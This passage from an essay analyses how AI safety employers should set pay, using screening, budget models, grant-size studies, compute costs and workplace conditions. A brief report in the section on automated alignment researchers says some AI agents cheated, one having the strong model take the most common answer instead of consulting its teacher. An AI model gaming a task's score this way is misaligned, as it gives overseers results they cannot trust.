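Anthropic tries to learn candidates' motives in interviews. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, described a "culture interview" that every candidate goes through. One applicant recalled being asked how they would feel if Anthropic gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its shares became worthless. Others remembered a milder question about safety decisions that could reduce revenue. Interviewers also ask about a moral dilemma the candidate has faced.

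Anyone can claim that they wouldn't mind losing the money. One candidate wrote online that they had admitted they would be unhappy if the shares fell to zero, and that the interviewer didn't seem to like the answer. If interviewers react this way, the question may reward people who are good at hiding their motives. Some candidates also pay thousands of dollars for coaching, and now that the question is public, they can practise an answer.

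Questions about past behaviour are harder to prepare for. An interviewer can ask about a project the candidate dropped because it wasn't useful, or a well-paid job they refused, and then check the story with former colleagues. The researcher who argued against using low pay as a filter recommended testing directly for the traits an employer wants, such as openness to changing one's mind about what to work on. The same researcher thought that people who deceive employers are a smaller problem than people who deceive themselves about the value of their projects, and neither an interview about money nor a pay cut would identify the second group.

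How much pay affects the commitment of the people hired depends on how accurately the employer screens applicants. Suppose a moderate salary attracts 100 qualified applicants, 60 of them committed, and a high salary attracts 200, 80 of them committed. The employer hires at random from those who pass its screening.

| Screening | Committed share of hires, moderate salary | Committed share of hires, high salary |
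|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 40% |
| Passes 80% of committed and 20% of uncommitted applicants | 86% | 73% |
| Passes 95% of committed and 5% of uncommitted applicants | 97% | 93% |

The higher salary makes the people hired much less committed on average if the employer doesn't screen, but only slightly less if screening is very good. With very good screening, the employer also has a third more candidates who are committed. Most employers probably can't reach the accuracy in the last row with interviews alone.

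Work trials can provide better evidence of commitment if the employer designs them to test it. The three-day trial that Schons and colleagues gave to IT consultancies had a set task and a score, so it measured skill. An employer could instead let candidates choose their own question and see whether they pick something important and admit when it isn't working. Almost anyone can keep up an act for three days, but doing so for several months is harder. Training fellowships like MATS can serve as longer trials, although people with children or a mortgage may not be able to leave a secure job for one.

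An employer could also pay the market rate and ask people to pledge part of it to charity. The labour-market post discusses an extreme version, in which the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that supports the movement, would only consider chief executive candidates who promised to give away everything above a modest income. The post says this would certainly produce committed candidates, but that it would be foolish to risk losing the best person for such an important job.

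A milder pledge could allow for differences in need. Suppose everyone earns $400,000 and promises to donate half of whatever they don't need. Someone who needs $200,000 would donate $100,000, and a parent who needs $350,000 would donate $25,000. A flat salary of $300,000 would leave the first person with the same amount after donations, but the parent couldn't afford to take the job.

Pledges to give away a percentage of wealth are weaker evidence of sacrifice when the wealth is enormous. Amodei has repeatedly pledged to give away 80% of his, according to Mills. Fore put his fortune at more than $25 billion, so the remaining 20% would still be more than $5 billion. For ordinary researchers, the bigger problem is that an employer can't easily enforce a promise to donate. If it makes the pledge a condition of the job and checks that people keep it, the pledge is effectively a pay cut and will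 put off some of the same candidates that lower pay would.

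## More researchers at lower pay or fewer at higher pay

An employer with good, committed candidates still has to decide how many to hire with its budget. dy's plan to hire twice as many people at half the salary leaves out costs other than salary, and it helps only if the people who accept the lower salary are nearly as good.

### A budget model

The following model is an illustration with invented figures. Let B be an employer's yearly budget, w the salary and c the other costs of one more researcher, such as computing and mentoring. The employer can afford

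N = B ÷ (w + c)

researchers. With a budget of $6 million, a salary of $400,000 and other costs of $200,000, N is 10. Halving the salary brings N to 15 and not 20, because each person still needs the other $200,000.

What those people produce depends on how good they are and on how much each extra person adds. A simple way to write this is

output = q(w) × N^a,

where q(w) is the average quality of the people the employer can hire at salary w. Quality here means useful work, so it covers commitment as well as skill. The exponent a shows how fast the benefit of extra people wears off. At a = 1, doubling the team doubles its output. At a = 0.7, doubling the team adds only 62%, because people duplicate each other's work, queue for the same computers or compete for the same manager's time.

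The 15 lower-paid researchers produce more than the 10 higher-paid ones if their average quality is more than (10 ÷ 15)^a times that of the smaller team. This threshold is 67% at a = 1, about 75% at a = 0.7 and 82% at a = 0.5. The faster the benefit of extra people diminishes, the closer the larger team's average quality has to be to the smaller team's.

The same reasoning gives a rule for small raises. Suppose a 1% raise improves average quality by e%, so that e is the elasticity of quality with respect to pay. The raise also increases the full cost of each researcher, but by less than 1%, because salary is only part of that cost. The increase is w ÷ (w + c) percent, and the team has to shrink by the same percentage, which reduces output by a × w ÷ (w + c) percent. Raising pay is therefore worthwhile as long as

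e > a × w ÷ (w + c).

At a salary of $400,000 and other costs of $200,000, the right-hand side is 0.67 if a is 1 and 0.47 if a is 0.7. To be justified, a 10% raise then has to make the average researcher about 7% better in the first case and 5% better in the second. If the salary is $200,000 instead and a is 0.7, the right-hand side is 0.35, so an employer that pays little can justify a raise more easily than one that pays a lot.

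### When people are scarce

The model assumes the employer can fill every job it can pay for. That assumption doesn't hold for METR, which says it could raise more money but can't find the people.

Suppose six suitable people would work for $200,000 and eight would work for $400,000, and each hire costs another $200,000 on top of salary. An employer with $6 million that offers the lower salary hires all six, spends $2.4 million and has no one else to hire with the rest. If it offers the higher salary, it hires eight and spends $4.8 million. It doesn't have to choose between higher pay and a larger team, because raising pay enlarges the team until the budget runs out or no more suitable people would come at any salary.

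The two extra researchers cost $1.2 million each, and the donors might have found a better use for that money. This matters when comparing this employer with the donors' other projects, but it doesn't give the employer a reason to prefer a larger, cheaper team, since no such team exists.

### How unequal researchers are

For an employer that is short of money, the case for high pay depends on how much better the better-paid researchers are. *Productivity Beliefs and Efficiency in Science* (Bertolotti, Myers and Tham, 2025) gives the most direct estimate for scientists. Knowledge can't be counted in units, so the paper uses a survey that asked professors at about 150 American universities and colleges how much salary they would give up for more research money or fewer administrative duties. A professor who can do a lot with an extra $100,000 of research money should be willing to give up more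 salary for it. The median professor would give up 10 cents of salary for each extra dollar of research funding.

From these answers, Bertolotti and colleagues calculated how productive each professor believed they were. After adjustments for field and other differences, professors at the 90th percentile believed they were about 30 times as productive as those at the 10th. Manufacturing firms at the 90th percentile are usually 1.5 to 5 times as productive as those at the 10th.

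The economists treat their estimate as an upper bound because people may misjudge themselves and the survey's choices were hypothetical. The survey also can't separate talent from advantages that successful professors have accumulated, such as a well-known laboratory. Still, professors who rated themselves higher published more.

Citations are very unequal too. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024) reports that the top 20% of AI papers received about 80% of the citations. But the same researcher can write one famous paper and ten that nobody reads, so an employer can't use this figure to decide which researchers to pay more.

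In the budget model, the more researchers differ in productivity, the less selective an employer has to become to make up for hiring fewer of them. Suppose an employer doubles salaries from $200,000 to $400,000, which cuts its team from 15 to 10. At a = 0.7, its typical researcher has to be a third more productive to make up for the smaller team. If the logarithm of productivity follows a bell curve and researchers at the 90th percentile of the field are 30 times as productive as those at the 10th, the employer has to hire people just below the 60th percentile instead of at the 50th. If they are five times as productive, it has to hire at about the 67th percentile. Either improvement sounds possible for twice the salary.

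But the employer also has to recognise the better candidates, and reviewers of research proposals find this hard. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* (Gigerenzer, Allen and colleagues, 2025) describes two analyses of about 130,000 grants from the US National Institutes of Health. The first found that proposals with better review scores went on to get more citations and patents, but the second found that this link came almost entirely from the top 2% of scores. Between the top 2% and the top 20%, where funders usually have to set the cutoff, scores predicted success barely better than chance. Even the result for the top 2% could partly reflect fame, since well-known scientists tend to win both grants and citations.

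An employer can learn more about a candidate from a work trial than a reviewer learns from a proposal. But if the employer still can't tell a researcher at the 60th percentile from one at the 50th, the larger pool of applicants that a high salary attracts will help it little.

Bertolotti and colleagues also estimated that total output would rise by about 160% if someone who knew every professor's productivity redistributed the existing research money and administrative duties within each field. Research budgets would vary less between professors than they do now, so the gain comes from giving the money to different people and doesn't require giving a few people much more. Like the productivity estimates, this is an upper bound, but it suggests that an employer should spend money on better selection before raising everyone's salary.

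### Superstar pay

AI companies already pay a few researchers far more than the rest. Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026) puts the earnings of the best-paid at more than $30 million a year, over ten times what most of their colleagues make. This gap doesn't necessarily mean that they are ten times as good.

Epoch AI argues that people who earn far more than their peers needn't be far better at their work. Usain Bolt won the 100 metres at the 2012 Olympics by 0.12 seconds, and few people remember who came second. Economists call this the superstar effect. It requires that one person's work reach a very large market and that a larger number of slightly worse people be unable to replace that person. Actors meet both conditions much better than truck drivers do. An American actor at the 90th percentile earns 4.2 times the median for actors, while the ratio for truck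 drivers is 1.4.

In AI, a single improvement to a model can reach almost a billion users, so even a small edge is worth a lot of money. Hiring more researchers is also a poor substitute for hiring better ones, because a company has only enough chips for a few large experiments at once. Epoch AI imagines a lab that can run ten experiments, where a superstar learns something from three and a very good researcher from two. Hiring a second very good researcher doesn't help much, because that person finds the same two things.

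The argument depends heavily on that last assumption. Suppose five of the ten experiments contain something to learn, and each very good researcher notices two of the five at random. Two such researchers will together notice 3.2 on average, slightly more than the superstar. A larger team fails to make up for lower individual skill only if its members have much the same blind spots, so an employer gets more out of a large team by hiring people who think differently.

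The first condition only partly fits safety research. A method that makes models more honest could also reach every user, since one company's use of it doesn't stop another from using it. But OpenAI can fund a small improvement from user revenue, while a nonprofit that invents a better test for deception earns nothing from it and depends on donors, who may or may not give more because the test is good. Being slightly better than a rival also matters less in safety research, because an AI company can run both the best test for deception and the second-best, whereas customers may all switch to the better chatbot.

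The market rate for a superstar also reflects a good deal besides research ability, including things that a safety nonprofit has less use for. According to Epoch AI, some researchers know the results of expensive experiments that rivals haven't run, and companies in a race may pay much more for a small advantage than it is worth to society.

Suppose a nonprofit can hire either one researcher with a market rate of $10 million or several with a market rate of $1 million, each half as good. If each hire also has $200,000 in other costs, the nonprofit can hire 8.5 of the $1 million researchers for the cost of the $10 million one. At a = 0.7, the 8.5 researchers together produce 4.5 times as much as one of them would alone, while the $10 million researcher produces twice as much. The $10 million researcher is the better choice only if a is below about 0.32, which would mean that extra people add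 little to output.

That may be true of some safety work. If a group needs someone to see that its whole approach is mistaken, eight people who can't may be no use. It is less likely of testing, where one person can check a model for deception while another checks it for dangerous knowledge of biology.

### What studies of grants show about team size

The value of a therefore matters, but nobody has measured it for AI safety. The closest evidence comes from studies of whether scientists with larger grants produce proportionally more.

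Fortin and Currie (2013), in *Big Science vs. Little Science*, followed 374 Canadian university researchers in three fields. They assumed, much as the budget model does, that a researcher's impact rises with funding raised to some power. If the exponent is below 1, a researcher with twice the money has less than twice the impact, and a funder gets more from many small grants than from a few large ones. They estimated these exponents:

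| Measure of impact | Animal biology | Chemistry | Ecology and evolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of papers | 0.40 | 0.84 | 0.39 |
| Citations to those papers | 0.76 | 1.14 | 0.73 |
| Citations to the most cited paper | 0.57 | 0.79 | 0.58 |
| Number of very highly cited papers | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.43 |

Only one estimate is above 1, and it is uncertain enough that the true value could be below 1. Funding explained at most 28% of the differences between researchers.

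Fortin and Currie tested whether concentrating money in large grants leads to more breakthroughs by comparing one researcher on a large grant with two who each had half as much. On average, the pair's best paper got more citations than the single researcher's, and the pair wrote 20% more of the very highly cited papers. Researchers whose grants grew didn't predictably have more impact afterwards. The best predictor of a researcher's later impact was their earlier impact, which is encouraging for employers that hire on track record.

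These exponents may even be too high, since funders presumably give larger grants to researchers they think are more able. But the grants pay for running costs such as supplies, fieldwork and students' salaries, so the study shows the effect of giving a professor a bigger group rather than higher pay.

*Concentration or dispersal of research funding?* (Aagaard, Kladakis and Nielsen, 2019), a later review of a wider range of studies, reached much the same conclusion. It screened 3,567 papers and found 19 studies that compared grant size with scientific performance. In 17 of them, larger grants were associated with worse performance, made no difference, or helped less and less above some threshold. The other two found a benefit but didn't test whether it shrank as grants grew.

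The thresholds vary widely. In one American programme for basic medical research, output rose only modestly once a laboratory had more than about $300,000, and fell above about $750,000. For basic research on mental health, returns began to diminish only with grants above about $4.5 million. An AI safety employer can't apply either number directly, because most of the evidence comes from North America and from biomedicine, and it measures success by papers and citations, which are a poor guide to whether AI has become safer.

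Aagaard and colleagues concluded that very small grants are inefficient too, and several of the studies they reviewed favour groups of about five to eight people. *Size, Accumulation and Performance for Research Grants* gives the same range as the minimum for an effective group, but offers no conclusive evidence that bigger groups do better. Bloch, Kladakis and Sørensen (2023), in *Size matters! On the implications of increasing the size of research grants*, discuss a case for large grants, which can bring economies of scale and give more money to top researchers.

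If those group sizes apply to safety research, an employer shouldn't pay so much that it can afford only three people. Beyond about eight people, the effect of hiring more depends on who leads them. In the example, the team of 10 could form two groups of five, and the team of 15 could form three. If the employer has a third person who can lead, the third group may add nearly as much as each of the first two, so a would be close to 1. Otherwise, the five extra people join the existing groups, and a is probably much lower. Lower salaries are therefore a better way to expand if some of the people who accept them can run their own projects.

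Another argument for having more researchers comes from Fortin and Currie, who suggest thinking of each grant holder as an experiment because nobody knows in advance who will discover something important. If each of 15 researchers has an independent 5% chance of a major result in a given year, the chance of at least one is 54%. Ten researchers would each need a chance of about 7.5% to do as well. The lower-paid researchers therefore have to be two-thirds as likely to succeed as the higher-paid ones, the same share as at a = 1. So an employer that hopes for rare breakthroughs has no special reason to prefer a small, highly paid team, as long as its researchers are trying different things.

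### The argument against paying for lone genius

*Why Sky-High Pay for AI Researchers Is Bad* (Sanders and Schneier, *Nature*, 2026) disputes the belief that one brilliant researcher can do the work of a whole group. It argues that science is a team activity and that research institutions should spend their money on building strong organisations instead of bidding for stars. It recommends that universities raise pay for graduate students and postdocs and limit pay growth for prominent professors.

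They cite a study of scientific papers from 1900 to 2011 in which papers by larger teams had more impact, and another in which the teams that Nobel laureates publish with grew steadily. They also point to LIGO, the global collaboration that first detected gravitational waves, and to Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures.

This evidence supports teamwork more than it supports equal pay. If a paper by ten people gets twice as many citations as a paper by two, it gets only 40% as many per author, so the large team may be a worse use of ten salaries. Promising projects may also attract more people, which would explain some of the larger teams' impact. And Google DeepMind adds bonuses and shares to its salaries, so it is not a good example of modest pay.

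Sanders and Schneier's argument is stronger for the most extreme offers. They mention a package of $250 million over four years that Meta reportedly offered one researcher. That $62.5 million a year would fund about 156 safety researchers, at $200,000 each in salary and $200,000 in other costs. At a = 0.7, the one researcher would have to be about 34 times as productive as the average member of that team. This is more than the gap that Bertolotti and colleagues found between the 90th and 10th percentiles, which was itself an upper bound. No safety nonprofit makes such offers, though. When the choice is between salaries of $200,000 and $400,000, the better-paid researchers need to be only a third or a half better, and science being a team activity doesn't make that implausible.

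*Harvard Is Wrong* (2026), a personal blog post, replies to the article. It argues that high pay may simply reflect how scarce the best people are and how much money depends on their decisions. It also argues that individuals often start the advances that teams then carry out, by redefining a problem or combining ideas for the first time. It cites the three-person limit on sharing a Nobel Prize as evidence, but this is weak support because the limit is a rule of the prize and applies no matter how many people contribute to a discovery.

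The better reply is the second half of Epoch AI's account. Teams may do nearly all the work, but somebody has to choose which experiments to run, and a bad choice wastes everyone's effort. If a better choice of projects makes each member of a ten-person team 10% more productive, the person who made it has added as much as one more researcher.

This is also compatible with much of what Sanders and Schneier want, because an employer doesn't have to pay everyone the same. With $6 million, it could pay one research leader $1 million and 12 others $200,000 each, with the rest covering other costs. At a = 0.7, this team of 13 does better than 10 people on $400,000 each as long as its average quality is at least 83% of theirs. A leader with unusually good judgement could make up for less experienced colleagues. But if the leader turns out to have ordinary judgement, the employer has wasted the difference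 between $1 million and an ordinary salary, so a good selection method is most valuable for this job.

### What a researcher costs besides salary

The $200,000 for other costs was an invented figure, and actual costs in 2026 can be much higher. AI researchers now hand much of their programming to AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, and the computing for this is expensive. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the median member of its research organisation was using more than $600 of this computing a day by mid-August, at OpenAI's customer prices, and the 90th percentile was above $7,000.

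Over 250 working days, that is $150,000 a year for the median and $1.75 million for the 90th percentile. OpenAI spends less than that to supply its own staff, but an outside nonprofit would have to pay roughly the customer price. The figures cover people who manage projects or maintain equipment as well as researchers, and they exclude the cost of the chips researchers use to train models in experiments.

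The cost of mentoring is harder to estimate. If a senior researcher on $500,000 spends a tenth of their time on each junior colleague, that adds $50,000 to the other costs of each colleague, and more if the senior researcher's own work is worth more than their salary. Large groups can also leave less time for mentoring. Aagaard and colleagues' review includes a 1985 warning that leaders of big groups become managers who spend nearly all their time on administration and funding applications, with little left for research or teaching junior staff.

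The table shows how different costs affect a $6 million budget. The first middle row adds no spending on AI agents to the original $200,000, the second adds $150,000, and the last row adds $1.75 million.

| Other costs per person | Researchers at $400,000 | Researchers at $200,000 | Quality the cheaper team needs, at a = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | 13.3 | 24 | 66% |
| $200,000 | 10 | 15 | 75% |
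| $350,000 | 8 | 10.9 | 80% |
| $1.95 million | 2.6 | 2.8 | 94% |

Halving the salary nearly doubles the team when other costs are low, as they might be for a mathematician who works mostly alone. It enlarges the team by only 9% when each researcher uses AI agents as heavily as the top tenth of OpenAI's researchers. An employer that will spend nearly $2 million a year on a researcher's computing would be unwise to save $200,000 by hiring someone clearly worse at using it.

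Few nonprofits will spend that much per person, but computing is already a large enough part of the cost to change the decision. It affects experimental groups much more than theoretical ones, so the two could sensibly choose different pay levels even if they hired equally able people.

### When AI agents do more of the research

Agents add to costs, but they also do work that employers used to hire people for, including some that needs judgement.

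*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compared AI models with 24 human experts on eight problems in AI research. On each problem, a model or an expert decided which experiment to run next and what to conclude from the result, while a separate AI agent wrote the code. Measured against the best human attempt at each problem, the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, reached comparable scores with less than half the computing time. Its runs cost $282 on average, while the experts' runs cost $9,123, most of which was pay.

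In May 2026 Epoch AI attributed the value of top researchers largely to their intuition about which experiments are worth running. It expected their pay to rise further as research shifted toward managing many AI agents. By October a model was better than the experts at choosing experiments, at least on small problems with a clear score. If that extends to larger problems, employers will have less reason to pay a lot for this skill.

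The test did not require the models to choose which problem to study. It also helped them by telling them how well they were doing. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the problems, the efficiency of the two models they tried fell by roughly half, though with so few problems the drop could be due to chance. Unlike the best human experts, another leading model rarely repeated an experiment to check whether a good result was luck. Safety researchers often have no score, and mistaking a lucky result for progress could do real harm.

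Two experiments from Anthropic's research fellowship tested AI agents on safety problems. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes the first, in which nine copies of a Claude model looked for better ways to train a strong AI model using a weaker one as its teacher. The task stands in for humans supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. Two human researchers spent a week on it and closed 23% of the gap between the weak model's performance and the best the strong model could do. The agents closed 97% after 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000. But their best method made no statistically significant difference when Anthropic tried it on one of its commercial models.

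In the second experiment, reported in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner set AI agents to find training methods that reduced each of ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and flattery. They also asked 28 experienced safety researchers for ideas on seven of them. The agents cost about $4 an hour to run, not counting the chips for training, and the humans were paid $150. On all seven, the agents found a method that beat the best human idea, after 6.4 hours on average. Starting the agents from a human idea did not improve their results.

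The comparison favored the agents because they could keep improving their methods and the humans couldn't. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 attempts, so it includes some luck. Chen and colleagues see the result as a reason to divide the work, with people choosing or building the tests, agents searching for methods that pass them, and people refining what the agents find.

An employer who cuts one salary from $400,000 to $200,000 could use the savings to buy about 9,000 hours of an agent's work at the first experiment's cost of $22 an hour. On a problem with a good automatic score, that may well be worth more than half of another researcher. So the employer may now have to choose between a well-paid researcher and a lower-paid one with more computing, rather than between a small team and a large one.

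Anthropic suggests that volume could make up for a lack of research taste, because cheap agents could try enough ideas to find what a brilliant researcher would have guessed. Variety mattered, as it does among humans. Agents that all started from the same place soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress. If volume does replace taste, the scarce skills become designing experiments well and checking the answers. Some agents in the first experiment tried to cheat. On mathematics problems, one found that the most common answer was usually right and had the strong model choose it without consulting its teacher.

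OpenAI reports that its staff still set the research priorities and judge which results to pursue, and that high-level planning makes up a minimal share of what its agents write. The agents also need supervision. On tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, a human stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful cases.

The two kinds of work that remain may call for different pay. Choosing what to study affects everything the agents then do, and several people with mediocre judgement can't easily replace one with good judgement. A high salary for that job is therefore easier to defend than it was when most of the budget went on people to run experiments. Checking is easier to divide, because ten people can each check a different agent's results, and a mistake by one needn't spoil the others' work. So an employer whose agents produce more results than its staff can check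 may gain more from hiring several careful researchers at moderate pay than from hiring one more exceptional researcher.

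## Prestige, colleagues and working conditions

An employer that can't match a researcher's highest salary offer may still provide a better job. How much less it can pay depends on whether dy was right that the best researchers care more about their surroundings and an employer's prestige.

Economists use the term "compensating differential" for a difference in pay that makes up for some other difference between two jobs. Suppose a researcher would be equally happy with $300,000 at an employer that lets her publish her results and $350,000 at one that keeps them secret. Publishing is worth $50,000 a year to her, so the first employer can hire her for $300,000 even if the second offers $340,000. Every other feature she cares about, such as the computers she can use or the city she has to live in, can be valued in the same way. These values differ from person to person, since some people would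 want extra pay to live in San Francisco and others would accept less.

### What scientists give up to publish

The best measurements concern the freedom to publish. Comparing salaries at companies that allow it with salaries at companies that don't can give the wrong answer, because the scientists may differ in ability. Suppose an open company pays Ana $300,000 and a secretive one pays Ben $250,000. Ana may be a better scientist than Ben, and the secretive company might have offered her $350,000. In that case she gives up $50,000 a year to publish, which comparing her salary with Ben's doesn't show.

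In 2004 the economist Scott Stern got around this problem by studying postdoctoral biologists who had several job offers. He compared the offers each person received, so differences in ability between people couldn't distort the result. More science-oriented employers offered the same person less money, even when he left out university jobs. The result depended on comparing offers to the same person. It may still overstate how much pay people give up to be able to publish, because employers that allow publishing may also be better places to work in other ways.

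The pay gap between two offers also doesn't show the most a scientist would give up to publish. Someone who gives up $30,000 might have been willing to give up $100,000. In *The Price of Silence*, Sauermann and Roach therefore asked 1,400 junior life scientists for the lowest salary they would accept at companies that differed only in their publishing rules. The answers varied widely, and some scientists seemed to see publishing as a burden.

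*Not all scientists pay to be scientists* (Sauermann and Roach, 2014) reports a later survey of more than 1,900 PhD candidates in science and engineering who were about to look for jobs. According to Harvard Business Review (2015), the median candidate wanted 18% more pay to take a job that didn't let them publish, while 24% of candidates wanted nothing extra. Among those most likely to go into industrial research, more than a third would have given up publishing for no extra pay, while others would hardly have done so at any price.

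For the median candidate, a $400,000 job without publishing is about as good as a $339,000 job with it. A nonprofit that lets people publish could therefore pay about 15% less than a company that doesn't, which is half the discount Lightcone uses. If the company also gives $200,000 a year in shares, the nonprofit would have to pay about $508,000 to match the offer.

A small employer might do better than we would expect from the median, because it needs only a few people and can look for those who care most about publishing. A secretive company can instead hire people who don't mind secrecy without paying them extra. Both strategies shrink the pool of candidates, which is a problem for a nonprofit that already struggles to fill its jobs.

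The percentages may not carry over to AI safety. The candidates were choosing between hypothetical jobs, and most of them had never earned much. A 15% pay cut is $15,000 on a $100,000 salary but $75,000 on a $500,000 salary. Nobody knows whether a senior machine learning researcher would give up $75,000 a year for the same freedom.

### Whether the best researchers care less about money

In the survey of life scientists, more able respondents wanted more money to give up publishing because they valued it more. The 2014 study found the same among candidates who had trained at top institutions and believed they were highly able. But these candidates also cost more to hire when the employer let them publish.

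For example, an average scientist might want $200,000 at a company that allows publishing and $220,000 at one that doesn't, while an excellent scientist might want $300,000 and $390,000. Allowing publishing saves the employer $20,000 on the average scientist and $90,000 on the excellent one, but the excellent one still costs $100,000 more. So dy may well be right that good conditions matter especially to the best researchers, but an employer with good conditions may still have to pay them more than an ordinary salary.

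Researchers' reasons for wanting to publish also matter. Those who want to contribute to science may accept lower pay for a whole career, but Sauermann and Roach warn that those who want papers because they lead to better jobs may later ask for higher wages or leave. A nonprofit that hires a promising researcher for less because its papers look good to AI companies may keep that researcher for only a few years.

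People also sort themselves between employers. *A taste for science?* (Roach and Sauermann, 2010) found that PhD students who preferred industry cared more about salary and access to resources, and less about science in the academic sense, than those who preferred academia. This fits the earlier report of computer science academics who turned down offers of more than $500,000 a year to work on AI safety. A nonprofit might therefore attract professors by offering freedom but need money to attract engineers from companies.

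The division has probably become less sharp in AI. *AI加速了科学，也在掏空大学* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿, cites Stanford University's AI Index figures on where people go after an AI doctorate. In 2011, about 41% went to companies and 42% to academia, compared with 71% and 20% in 2022. Tastes are unlikely to have changed that much in eleven years, so many people who would once have become professors must have found company jobs more attractive, for their pay, their resources or both.

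### Whether good conditions replace high pay

The same employer often offers both high salaries and good conditions, because a very productive company can afford to do better than its rivals on both. Compensating differentials alone would make jobs with good conditions pay less.

*Pay and Beyond* (Castaneda, Bone and Stephany, 2026) examined pay and benefits in about ten million American job advertisements from 2018 to 2025. It counted a job as an AI job if the advertisement asked for at least one of 279 AI skills, and searched the text for six kinds of benefit. AI jobs were more likely than similar jobs to offer remote work and parental leave, and to describe an inclusive culture. They were no more likely to offer paid leave or help with tuition fees. By the end of 2025, AI jobs also paid almost 30% more than comparable jobs.

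Besides comparing AI jobs with other jobs, Castaneda and colleagues tested whether AI skills add less to pay in jobs that offer a given benefit. For example, if AI skills added 25% to pay in office jobs but 15% in remote ones, remote work would be replacing part of the pay. Before generative AI took off in late 2022, the largest companies tended to offer AI workers both high pay and good benefits, while small and medium-sized ones used benefits partly in place of pay. The difference has since narrowed. For most benefits, the recent trend is towards replacing pay, and in companies of every size, remote work now goes with a smaller premium for AI skills.

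These results can't settle the question for AI safety. Only about a third of the advertisements gave a salary, and many of the AI jobs were in fields such as marketing and finance. An employer can also advertise an "inclusive culture" without changing its working conditions. The study compares different jobs rather than offers to the same person, so it can't rule out the problem with Ana and Ben. Companies may offer both remote work and higher pay to the same unusually good candidates, which would make remote work look like less of a substitute for pay than it is.

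At the top of the field, the jobs that pay the most also offer good working conditions. Sarah Soule, dean of Stanford's business school, worries about losing professors to AI companies. The News International's *Stanford GSB dean admits 'I worry' about losing faculty to AI* (2026) lists the attractions as computing power, data and the prospect of a stock market listing. 爱范儿 describes a working paper that followed about 42,000 AI researchers in the United States. Annual earnings of the top 1% in companies rose from $595,000 to $1.94 million, while those of the top 1% in universities rose from $301,000 to $392,000. About 70% of the researchers who moved to companies were still there five years later.

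So a nonprofit can't assume that good conditions will make up for lower pay. It has to offer conditions that the companies don't.

### Whether better colleagues raise output

Good colleagues are part of what dy meant by surroundings. Since a larger team costs more, it matters whether colleagues make one another more productive or are just pleasant to have around.

It is hard to test whether good colleagues make researchers more productive, because good researchers choose to work near each other. The economist Fabian Waldinger got around this by studying the Nazi government's dismissal of Jewish and politically unwelcome scientists from German universities, which began in 1933. Some departments lost many of their best people while others lost none. Among the physicists, chemists and mathematicians who stayed, Waldinger found no evidence that those who lost colleagues in their own department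 published less or worse work afterwards, even when the colleagues were outstanding.

In a separate study of mathematics departments, Waldinger found that PhD students, by contrast, did much worse after their university lost its best professors. A one-standard-deviation increase in professor quality raised a student's chance of eventually becoming a full professor by about 10 percentage points.

Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Jialan Wang followed people who had written papers with 112 leading life scientists who died early and unexpectedly. The co-authors' output, adjusted for quality, fell by 5% to 8% and didn't recover. The fall was larger for those who worked on topics similar to the dead scientist's, and working in the same place made less difference.

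The results fit together if ideas pass mainly between people who work on the same problem, wherever they sit. In that case, an employer with ten researchers on unrelated topics gains little from having them in the same building, and a researcher at a tiny nonprofit can still have excellent collaborators elsewhere. For an experienced researcher whose work is worth $400,000 a year, a change of 5% to 8% is worth $20,000 to $32,000. That may justify accepting a somewhat lower salary to work with the right collaborators, but not accepting half of Google's salary.

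The effect could be larger in AI safety, because people who run experiments on language models share code and computers and often can't do a project alone, whereas mathematicians in the 1930s needed little from their colleagues. Beginners probably gain the most, as the students Waldinger studied did. For a new graduate, joining an employer with several good mentors may be worth more over a career than a higher starting salary.

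Small groups can also give their staff more colleagues by sharing offices. METR rents space in Constellation, a research centre that also hosts some AI company staff, according to a METR statement quoted in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026). That puts METR's 35 people near many more who work on similar problems, without METR having to hire them.

### Computing, unreleased models and publishing

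There seems to be no published survey of why AI safety researchers chose their employers. Some have explained their decisions publicly, but their accounts are a biased sample. People who move on principle have more reason to write about it than people who move for money, and few would want to name money as their main reason.

The companies' greatest advantage is their research resources. When Anca Dragan, a professor at Berkeley, joined Google DeepMind, she said she needed the data, computing power and budget to work on the safety of the most advanced models, 爱范儿 reports. Universities independently built about 65% of large machine learning models in the early 2010s, but less than 10% in the 2020s. Joey Gonzalez, also at Berkeley, expects most colleagues on leave at AI companies to stay there. 张, in *美国顶尖教授批量离校加入OpenAI、Anthropic等AI巨头*, quotes him as saying it would be very hard to give up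 such resources and return to students with very limited equipment.

Even academics who chose to stay outside the companies accept this point. In *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs* (2026), Frazier of the University of Texas and Bharat Chandar of Stanford note that people at the companies use models months ahead of anything the public can get. They also warn that society may lose the expertise it needs to govern AI as professors and students leave universities.

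A few outside groups are getting closer to the companies' level of access. In September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving a team of outside evaluators, such as METR, ongoing access like an employee's. METR can now offer candidates access that almost no other nonprofit can, but the commitment does little for university laboratories or grant-funded researchers.

Access to a company's internal evidence can also limit what outsiders publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could publish its overall conclusions about risk and disclose that Anthropic had removed material. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to protect information that could help other AI developers. A researcher may therefore have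 less freedom to publish on such a project than at a university, though a university researcher would not have seen the evidence at all.

Outside groups generally still have the advantage in publishing, but companies vary. Apple began letting its AI researchers publish in 2016 to attract and keep them (SiliconANGLE, 2016). In a *career update*, Nicholas Carlini, who studies the security of AI models, wrote that he left Google DeepMind for Anthropic, another AI company, partly because getting papers approved had become considerably harder. If a company's publishing rules become stricter, a nonprofit has a chance to hire some of its researchers, but so does every rival company with looser rules.

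### Standing, careers and location

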